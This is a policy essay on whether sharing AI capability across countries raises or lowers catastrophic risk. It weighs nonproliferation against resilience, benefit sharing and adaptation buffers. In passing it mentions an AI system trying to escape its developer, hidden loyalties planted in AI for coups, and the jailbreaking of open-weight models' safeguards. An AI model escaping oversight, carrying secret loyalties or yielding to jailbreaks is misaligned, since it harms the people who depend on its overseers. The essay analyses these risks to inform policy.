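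How much higher p is in such places has to be measured, and a rich country's regulators don't guarantee a low p. For example, the agents that hacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Weak oversight is most worrying where it coincides with powerful AI. Unlike the critics, Qi would strengthen institutions in these countries without broadly limiting the spread of capability. This policy would lower p without changing n.

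### What the formula leaves out

The most important objection to the many-actors argument is that n is the number of groups that have access to a dangerous capability and could use it, not the number of countries. A health ministry that gives 5,000 nurses a diagnostic app does not raise n, because the app doesn't enable any of them to cause a worldwide catastrophe. But n may rise by thousands in an afternoon if a developer publishes a model that can guide amateurs through making a pandemic virus, and the new groups may be in countries that have never received any AI aid.

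Access to a model is also only part of what an attacker needs. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill on a large scale and made sarin, a nerve agent. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, far short of a global catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with AI could do much worse, because AI could help it design a pathogen, obtain materials and spread the result. The group would still have to do the laboratory work and avoid the police.

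Many actors would gain access even without help. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered a public-private body that would bring advanced AI to underserved societies, and warned that the technology's potential for harm might hamper the body's work. But they also expected that cheaper computing and better algorithms could eventually make harmful systems "accessible to a large number of actors". An aid project may therefore add far less risk than the formula's total.

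The other common objection is that actors' chances are not independent. *Safety Cases* (2024), which concerns AI systems inside a single company, calls the formula a "naive model" for this reason. If the company caught one system trying to escape, it would watch similar systems more closely, and later attempts would be less likely to succeed. Governments would probably react to a foiled attack in the same way. But Bostrom expects people to imitate a successful attack, which could make further attacks more likely.

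This objection weakens the argument less than it may seem to. If each of 1,000 actors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% if they act independently, and it cannot exceed 10% however their actions are linked. It would be only 0.01% if either all of them caused a catastrophe or none did. Independence is therefore close to the worst case. Linked failures, such as a flaw in a model that everyone uses, would instead make several disasters at once more likely.

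A more serious problem is that p may change when n does. A new developer may push the existing ones to hurry and take more risks, while new defenders may make every attack less likely to succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against multiplying capability, access and other factors together, because the routes to disaster differ and can affect one another.

Expert surveys cannot settle the values either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, assuming no additional safety measures. A catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and could result from misuse, an accident or an AI system with the wrong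 goals. Saeri and colleagues stress that such figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

Spread evenly over five years, that estimate is a little under 5% a year. The formula gives about that total both for 500 actors with a 1 in 10,000 chance each and for five actors with a 1 in 100 chance each. In the first case, limiting access would be an important way to reduce the risk. In the second, the urgent task would be making the five developers safer, and another hundred minor actors would raise the total by only about one percentage point.

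The many-actors argument is therefore most convincing at the upper levels of access, especially for training frontier models. Few organisations can do this now, and each newcomer could lose control of a powerful system, publish its weights, let someone steal them or refuse to join a halt. For running and adapting open-weight models, the strength of the argument depends on what the model can do. The argument is weakest for hosted models, where the provider's safeguards still apply.

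The risk from a regional pool of processors is harder to assess. A model that its members trained themselves would add little danger, but the same chips could run many copies of a downloaded model that someone had altered to stop it refusing harmful requests.

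## The case that wider diffusion lowers the risk

According to the many-actors argument, each new holder of a capability adds danger. Supporters of wider diffusion reply that this leaves out the danger of excluding countries. A government with no stake in AI may ignore the rules for it or try to catch up regardless of the risks, and its hospitals and power grids may have no defence against attackers who use AI. The case for diffusion consists of five claims, about the legitimacy of rules, the incentive to obey them, defence, racing and the concentration of power. Each rests on its own premises, so some could be right and others wrong.

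### Rules that most countries had no part in

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of the seven major AI initiatives. Only the seven rich democracies of the G7 had joined all of them. All 29 countries in the UN's Western group had joined at least one, compared with 10 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group.

The Advisory Body accepts that governments may experiment in small groups at first, but argues that such groups cannot make rules that work worldwide. If countries agreed to forbid some kind of AI, as many have forbidden human cloning, they could enforce the ban only if governments everywhere accepted it and someone monitored compliance. The absent countries also have different priorities. The major initiatives paid relatively little attention to topics such as access to computing power and the use of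 AI in armed conflict.

At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world, allAfrica reports. Mottley complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. When asked, she agreed that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), saying that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". They object that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

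The argument holds only if governments are more likely to enforce rules they helped write, and if the governments now excluded from writing them matter for safety. The second condition is doubtful for frontier training, since the United States and China could restrain most frontier developers without asking the other 191 UN members. It is much stronger for rules that every country has to enforce at home, such as checks on chip smuggling or on orders for the DNA of dangerous viruses, because a smuggler needs only one country that ignores violations.

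Countries don't need much technology to have a say in the rules either. The 111 newcomers at the Geneva dialogue didn't need a computing cluster to attend. They do need officials who understand AI, so training regulators would probably do more for legitimacy than supplying processors.

### Limits in exchange for benefits

A state may consider a rule legitimate and still break it because it would give up too much by obeying. Benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits, could give such a state more reason to comply. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that leading AI states could make access conditional on safety standards.

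For example, suppose a testing standard would cost a country's AI industry $50 million a year but give the country only $20 million worth of protection, because most of the benefit goes to its neighbours. The country will probably refuse. If accepting the standard also brings $40 million worth of access to models and cloud computing, the country gains $10 million overall.

Some proposals would also penalize states that stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes a scheme in which a state could be certified only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, should be a condition for access to markets.

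This claim is compatible with strict limits on who develops AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international body that would develop advanced AI while its members stopped everyone else from doing so. Members would share the resulting advances, which cost little or nothing to give to one more country, without spreading the ability to build the most dangerous systems. Even states with no access to the internal research would have reasons to join, including economic benefits and greater safety.

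The bargain depends on being able to withdraw the benefit from a state that breaks the rules, which is possible with hosted models but not with downloaded ones. The UN plan's preference for open models therefore weakens the incentive, and so does every good open-weight model that a country can get without signing an agreement.

The possibility of withdrawal also endangers the recipient. If a country built its clinics around a foreign system, the supplier could demand diplomatic favours that have nothing to do with safety, or break its promise and leave the country worse off than before. Dennis and colleagues recommend mechanisms to hold donors to their commitments. They cite Atoms for Peace, an American programme that promoted peaceful nuclear technology, as a model for a bargain on AI, though people disagree about how well such bargains have worked.

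### Many defended societies or one guarded gate

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should prepare for the spread of AI instead of trying to prevent it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend a policy of resilience, a society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever causes it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can lack the context to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. A criminal planning to steal passwords might ask it for a persuasive email to a company's employee, but a marketing department could make the same request. Refusing fails honest users, while complying may help the criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences must lie at later stages of an attack, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. To stop a biological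 attack, they would put the checks where people buy materials and equipment.

They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, since the main techniques are public knowledge and training costs keep falling. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A leak or a cheaper training method could defeat the restrictions at once and leave a society that relied on them unprepared.

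To take invented figures, a single barrier with a 99% chance of holding each year has almost a 10% chance of failing within a decade, and nothing else stops an attacker once it fails. If an attacker must instead get past four independent defences, each of which stops only half of all attempts, about 6% of attempts succeed, though real defences are rarely independent. The two approaches can also be combined, and placing the four defences behind the barrier would lower the attacker's chances further.

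Restrictions can also leave many people dependent on the same few models. One flaw would then expose all their users, as happened in the 2000s when self-spreading malicious programs called worms attacked computers running Microsoft Windows. Software companies responded by improving their products and paying people who reported flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws were free to both attackers and defenders, and became standard for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

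Aid that builds resilience could benefit the donors as well. Dennis and colleagues note that defensive AI in one country can stop a cyberattack before it spreads to others, and that AI can help detect disease outbreaks. As a precedent for sharing such tools with rivals, they point out that the United States gives China satellite position data to prevent collisions.

But defence doesn't come automatically with adoption. A hospital that installs a diagnostic app has one more system to protect. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that even the American government has invested too little in resilience, because building it takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas an executive order can restrict a few companies. Building resilience will be harder still for a country with no computer security team.

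Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that short restrictions may help if defenders use the time to prepare. They still expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience "the most neglected component" of defence. If that forecast is right, restrictions mostly determine how long societies have to prepare. If governments could keep the most dangerous models private for decades, the case against nonproliferation would be much weaker.

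This case would also be weaker if AI soon became far more capable than people. Such fast progress would leave less time to build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that open model releases and wide availability might make a superintelligence harder to control. They consider this risk speculative, and recommend both measures cautiously while staying ready to change course. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects a profound jump in capabilities and disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly.

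### Less reason to race

A government may rush its AI programme because it fears what will happen if another country wins. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states could make losing less harmful by promising the others a share of profits and useful technology. Ho and colleagues also suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that an international body offering legitimate access to powerful AI might reduce instability between competing states.

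Whether sharing with a state discourages it from racing depends on what it receives. Suppose a state must spend 5 to enter a race for a prize worth 100, and has a 10% chance of winning. Racing gains it 5 on average, and staying out gains it nothing. If the leader credibly promises it 8 for staying out, the state does better by accepting. If the leader instead gives it technology that raises its chance of winning to 20%, racing gains it 15 on average. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models in which sharing speeds up a race in much this way, by narrowing the gap between the leader and a state that would otherwise have given up.

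The claim therefore holds only if the promise is believable and the benefit doesn't help the recipient catch up. It also depends on governments racing mainly because they fear exclusion, since a government that wants to dominate its rivals won't settle for a share of the profits.

Most aid recipients are not in the AI race, so sharing with them does little to slow it directly. The United States and China matter most. Dennis and colleagues consider whether an American government with a commanding lead might offer its competitors limited benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe, but they expect this to be politically difficult.

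### Wide access as a check on power

Guterres said in Bridgetown that AI is driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, but soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can leak a plan. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state or a chief executive could replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others, including an army, later use. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

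Wider access makes it harder for one group to seize power through sole access to advanced AI, because rivals with comparable AI could detect and resist the plot. It might also let more outsiders examine the models and find secret loyalties in them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build leading models, only their own researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs. But wider access would do little to stop a president from replacing soldiers with obedient machines. Preventing that would take laws, courts and legislators inside the country.

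The same concern arises between countries. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could use their control of AI to extract concessions, as countries that control oil or financial infrastructure do now.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much the number of developers matters. Each frontier developer has a 1% chance per year of trying to seize power with its AI, and each rival independently has an even chance of stopping it. With k developers, the yearly chance of a successful seizure is about:

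*k × 1% × 0.5^(k − 1)*

The table compares this with the chance that every developer would comply with a halt to AI development, again assuming a 95% chance for each. All the inputs are invented.

| Frontier developers | Yearly chance of a successful seizure | Chance that all comply with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 2 | 1% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 60% |

Here a second developer doesn't lower the risk of a seizure of power, because it might attempt one as well as prevent one. Adding more developers after that lowers the risk steeply but makes a halt less likely to succeed. This gives people a reason to want more frontier developers if they fear tyranny more than runaway AI, and fewer if they fear runaway AI more.

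The model probably overstates the protection, because rivals are not really independent. Five companies in one country may restrain each other's chief executives, but their government could take control of all five. Only developers in other countries with AI of similar strength could then check that government's power, and development aid will not create such developers.

Aid can provide some protection against foreign pressure, since a ministry with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on a foreign supplier. That wouldn't be enough to resist a state with far stronger AI. Being a few months behind may be tolerable now, but it could become decisive if AI greatly accelerated its own development.

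Countries could also share control over a few systems instead of building more of them. Outside auditors could inspect a developer's models, and the most dangerous uses could require approval from several governments. MAGIC would go furthest by giving one international body a monopoly on advanced AI, but anyone who captured that body would face no rival. Restrictions on AI can also concentrate power. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments enforcing nonproliferation would end up deciding which models companies may release and which research they may publish.

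The weakest point of this claim is that a recipient government may use AI against its own people. A model that summarises patients' notes can also summarise intercepted messages, and a downloaded copy lets the secret police do this without a foreign company noticing. The aid would then make power more equal between countries but less equal within the recipient country. Who gets access within a country therefore matters as much as which country gets it. Giving access to courts, universities, journalists and opposition parties as well as the government would spread power more than installing a single system in the interior ministry.

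Repression in one country is not in itself a global catastrophe, but authoritarian rule might become almost impossible to reverse across much of the world if dozens of governments could watch everyone and no longer needed loyal police officers. The argument that wider access reduces the risk of a single world tyranny is strongest when that access extends to several independent frontier developers. With less access than that, the benefit is smaller, and recipients that abuse the technology could cancel it out.

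### Fairness is a separate argument

Many people support sharing AI because they think poor countries deserve a share of it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives five moral arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. The arguments are based on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where a person is born, the shared history of human knowledge and the injustice of the world economy. One example is the obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The London family that invented them in the 1600s kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business.

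Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate this moral claim from any right to a say in how the technology is governed and from the need to control its risks. The distinction matters because a cash share of AI companies' profits could satisfy much of the moral claim without giving anyone a new capability. An offer that persuaded a rich state to stop racing might make the world much safer but give nothing to the poor.

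A moral duty to share AI can justify accepting some risk, but it isn't evidence that sharing lowers the risk. Someone can reasonably hold that rich countries owe poor ones a life-saving medical AI system even if sharing it slightly raises the risk of catastrophe. When Guterres says that AI must reduce inequality, he is making a moral demand that can stand whether diffusion raises or lowers the risk.

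### Adoption or a real share

The argument about defence holds even if countries only adopt AI, provided that adoption includes defensive tools and people who can use them. A power company can use a hosted model to find flaws in its software without helping to build the model. The bargain over safety rules can also work through adoption, if the service is valuable and the provider can withdraw it.

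Legitimacy requires a share in decisions. A country with little AI can have that share by helping to write the rules, but using foreign AI in every school may give a country no influence over them. The kind of sharing that would discourage racing depends on the state. Access and money may satisfy a country that could never compete, but a serious competitor would probably demand a lasting share of the profits and some control over how the leader used its AI.

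Checking concentrated power requires the most, either independent development near the frontier or joint control over those who do it. The civil society coalitions want something much closer to this when they call for global public compute and object to systems that the South has no control over.

Most current aid pays for AI adoption, so it could at most support the claims about defence and bargaining. A farming app with no security work or safety conditions would contribute almost nothing to either.

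## The case that it depends on what is shared, when and on what terms

A farming app and the weights of a frontier model are so different that a single verdict on sharing them is probably wrong. Some researchers therefore think that whether spreading AI raises or lowers catastrophic risk depends on what a programme shares, how long after the capability first appeared it does so, and what the recipient agrees to in return.

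### What is shared

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three kinds. A donor can share the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, or the money made from AI.

Development resources are compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. They give the recipient the most freedom. A team with its own processors can build a model for a language that no company serves, but it could also build something harmful. Even well-meaning new developers can raise the risk if existing ones cut their safety tests short in response. These resources are much less useful separately than together. Processors alone do little for a country without engineers or data, which limits both the benefit and the danger of sharing them.

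Sharing access to a model saves the recipient the cost of developing one. The main risk is misuse, which is harder to prevent once people can download the model. Price often keeps people from using hosted models. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average yearly income in low-income countries. A subsidy could bring in many new users without loosening any safeguards.

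Sharing money does not directly give anyone a new capability, although a government could spend it on processors. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues see mostly practical problems with this approach. Directors have duties to shareholders, recipient governments may interfere with the payments, and donors often break their promises. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

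The safest kind of sharing is therefore the least satisfying to a government that wants control over its own technology. Dennis and colleagues would start with projects that carry little risk under any theory, such as internet connections and narrow applications for health or farming. They are less sure about general-purpose models, because removing only the capabilities that matter for national security could be difficult.

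### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

A transfer of AI capability that is reckless one year can be nearly harmless a few years later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts most of what Hendrycks and colleagues believe about terrorist misuse but rejects the conclusion that governments should try indefinitely to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

Her reason is that policies can have two kinds of target. A frontier target is the best system in existence, whatever it can do. Training that system costs more every year and may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so only a few developers can do it and governments can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching that level may take a world-class cluster at first, but Toner writes that a gaming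 chip in a laptop is often enough only a couple of years later.

Terrorist misuse is a problem of fixed capability, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

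### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the fall in cost with a simple model. If a developer spends *i* dollars on training compute, the model's performance *p* is:

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Here *f_h* converts dollars into computing operations, and *f_a* converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. The number of operations a dollar buys on the chips used for AI has doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms have halved the operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 160-fold in four years. The actual drop was similar. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

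The improvement reduces the money needed to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). The biggest spenders also move ahead, because the same money buys better performance (the performance effect). The table assumes that a capability costs $1 billion when it first appears and that its cost falls fourfold a year, roughly the rate in the projection that Kembery cites.

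| Years since the capability appeared | Cost of reaching it | What a $1 billion training run would have cost in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $63 million | $16 billion |
| 4 | $4 million | $256 billion |
| 6 | $240,000 | $4 trillion |

By the fourth year, a country with a $33 million share of the proposed UN fund could afford to train such a model several times over, and a university department could do the same by the sixth. The leading company would by then have far more capable models.

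Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, which gives everyone else some warning. But a specialised biological model could become dangerous without anyone having used a large cluster. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same period. The largest developers also can't stay far ahead once a task is nearly solved, as reading handwritten digits has been since the early 2000s, so defenders might then have no better model than attackers. And a developer that publishes its weights immediately lets everyone else use the model without paying to train it.

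### Using the time

Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During that time, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building the best models' abilities into ordinary security software, and planning how an economy would recover. For biological attacks, her suggestions include checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stocks of protective equipment, disease monitoring, and drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

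Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a more systematic way to find such measures. They describe a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three:

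- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly. Governments could agree to track and prosecute people who attack power grids.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. A grid operator could use AI to find and repair flaws in its software.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. Hospitals could install backup generators, and engineers could practise restarting the grid.

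The expected damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Halving all three would cut the expected damage to an eighth and would not require controlling who has the model.

But societies adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they understood them. A two-year buffer does little for a country where nobody is preparing, so aid that pays for a computer security team may improve safety more than a donor's choice between two models.

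Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, for instance by keeping new frontier models private and releasing open equivalents months or years later. The other is to recognise the danger earlier through forecasts and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to able to help novices create known pathogens, Toner judged that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Buffers may be short. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will match the hacking abilities of frontier models in slightly less than a year, if it has not already.

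She disagrees with supporters of nonproliferation less than it seems. She finds that many of them, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start, which she also favours. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want lasting restrictions.

### Where the timing argument fails

Toner is pessimistic about the world's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. The preparations might also be too hard to finish in time. In biology, attackers may have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They think governments may have to restrict such capabilities early.

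Toner also worries that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Goemans (2026) describes how users can improve a system without changing its underlying model, by giving it more computing power for each problem, connecting it to better software, or supplying restricted material such as biological data. A model that passed every safety test on release might therefore become dangerous two years later. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights should leave a margin for later improvements.

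The argument doesn't extend to loss of control. Toner writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues suggest some measures, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and removing harmful AI systems from important roles, but these depend on people still being able to overrule the systems. Halting development would be a more direct safeguard, but Pilz and colleagues point out that the access effect makes a long halt harder to sustain, because each year more developers could break it.

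Toner therefore treats frontier development differently. Chip export controls can limit how many developers have a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, even though they cannot stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement.

### Trading access for safety standards

A donor can also set conditions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal, under which an International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards. The organisation would certify only states with suitable laws and the ability to enforce them, while national regulators would license and inspect companies.

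The penalty for failing would be commercial. Participating states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and they could also refuse to sell that state AI chips and models. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from operating in the country if their home state falls short.

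Governments are usually tempted to let others bear the cost of enforcing trade penalties. Trager and colleagues would address this by eventually making enforcement a condition of certification. If Kenya were certified and kept buying AI products from an uncertified neighbour, it could lose its own certificate and, with it, access to every other member's market. So governments that wanted to ignore the penalties would have to do so together.

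Developing countries would get several things in return. The organisation could monitor AI companies on behalf of states that lack the staff to do so themselves. It or a separate body would share safe AI technology and help widen access to AI's benefits. States without frontier developers would have seats on the board. Trager and colleagues would also let a small group of states begin and others join later.

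The scheme covers only civilian AI and works only if governments can agree on the standards. The framework that Guterres requested in Bridgetown includes common approaches to testing, which could form part of that agreement. But Gill has said the framework is neither a treaty nor regulation, so it would probably carry no trade penalties.

Conditions can also apply to a single transfer. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify the jobs on shared computers to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Future chips might contain adjustable controls for the same purpose, but these still need a lot of research.

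### Three cases

Suppose first that a donor pays for a hosted model that advises farmers on crops. The donor is providing access to a narrow service, and the host can block requests unrelated to farming. The capability is also old enough that timing hardly matters. Strict safety conditions would add paperwork and prevent almost no misuse. A more realistic danger is that the model makes a mistake, since sending the wrong planting date to a million farms could ruin a region's harvest. Local agronomists should test the advice before it goes out, and the contract should give the government time to find another supplier if the host withdraws.

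A regional processor pool needs more care because its members could use it for almost anything. If the donor rents them cloud computing, it can adjust or end their access later, which it cannot easily do once it has shipped the chips. Either way, the operator should know who is using the machines and watch for dangerous jobs. The rules also need regular revision, because a limit based on the number of chips does not account for better algorithms. If algorithms for language models improved as fast as those for image recognition, the pool of 2,750 processors described earlier could do after three years what 44,000 can do today.

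Even so, such a pool is small compared with the largest commercial deals. Toner told the careers charity 80,000 Hours of reports that the United Arab Emirates was getting hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips. That is at least seventy times as many as in the pool, and enough to matter for frontier development. Export controls suit a deal of that size but would be excessive for a pool that a few universities use to adapt language models.

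Timing matters most when releasing the weights of a frontier model. Publishing them at launch would end the adaptation buffer for everything the model can do, while publishing them two years later might add little risk if equally capable models were already free to download. Conditions on release do little, because a licence cannot stop a terrorist and a copy given to one ministry may leak. Instead of publishing the weights, the developer could offer hosted access to the public and closer access to trusted researchers, and let defenders use the model first. Waiting two years would not make publication safe if the model gave attackers an advantage that no defence could match.

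### Objections to conditions

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect benefit sharing to reinforce the power of the United States and China. They cite global health, where poorer countries provide genetic resources for research but usually don't receive the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. Dennis and colleagues describe how sharing AI could go similarly wrong if a leading state restricted a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offered to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions.

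Trager and colleagues reply that a mixed board would help to prevent abuse. But they partly concede the objection by also considering weighted votes and permanent seats for powerful states, which might otherwise refuse to join. Wiaterek and Snoeij put more hope in countries with bargaining power of their own, such as India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. Conditions also differ in whom they protect. Screening DNA orders protects everyone, including the recipient, while a requirement to buy all cloud services from the donor's companies protects only their sales.

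The dependence that conditional access creates is harder to avoid. An agreement could let the supplier withdraw access only for listed safety breaches, with an independent body deciding whether one had occurred, and the recipient could keep a second supplier. But a country that could replace the service immediately would have little reason to obey the conditions, so the bargain works only if some dependence remains.

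Critics also doubt that anyone could enforce the conditions. Dennis and colleagues note that no court enforces international promises the way domestic courts enforce contracts. Trager and colleagues answer that members would enforce the scheme through their own trade laws. That works only if the members' markets are large enough for exclusion to hurt, and the American market might not be among them because the US government is hostile to global governance of AI. Countries that export few products containing AI would have little to lose by staying out, so they would join only if they wanted the technology and monitoring on offer.

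Software is also harder to stop at a border than an unsafe aircraft, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Compute is easier to control because two countries cannot use the same chip at once. Conditions on sharing are therefore more likely to hold for frontier training and hosted services than for models that anyone can already copy.

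## How much misuse risk aid adds when models are already available

Someone who can already download a model doesn't need aid to get it. The many-actors argument depends on how many people are able to cause a catastrophe, and aid raises that number only if it gives a dangerous person an ability they lacked and would not soon have got elsewhere. Measurements from 2026 suggest that most aid rarely does this, with a few important exceptions.

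### Marginal risk as a method

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk, the risk a programme adds. The analyst names a specific threat, then estimates how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences deal with it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that the model makes things worse. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could handle the extra danger and writes down the assumptions.

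Suppose a ministry installs an open-weight model, and a contractor uses it to break into a power company. Without the ministry's copy, the contractor could download the same model at home and rent processors to run it, or pay a criminal to do the job. The ministry's copy adds only the advantage of a free machine that nobody is watching, which might save the contractor some money and make the attack harder to trace.

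The method can understate cumulative risk because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise attackers' chances of success by 5% over the previous one, each increase looks small, but together they raise those chances by 63%. A donor adds to this increase by paying a developer to publish a new, more capable model, but not by installing models that are already free.

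### What anyone can already get

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each leading open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

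Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ somewhat. Edwards and Emberson (2026), writing for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, found an average lag of four months since January in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen.

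For misuse, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking matters more than how far they lag in general ability, and the hacking lag seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two slightly older open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged one of those two models, GLM-5.2, to be significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Overall, the lag is roughly half a year and may be narrowing.

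The safeguards on these free models are poor. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). None of those techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits what SaferAI found.

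Chinese developers have started to take some precautions. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners access (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). That gives defenders very little time to adapt. Moonshot went further and reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) before it published the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Someone with enough skill and computing power might be able to train the ability back in.

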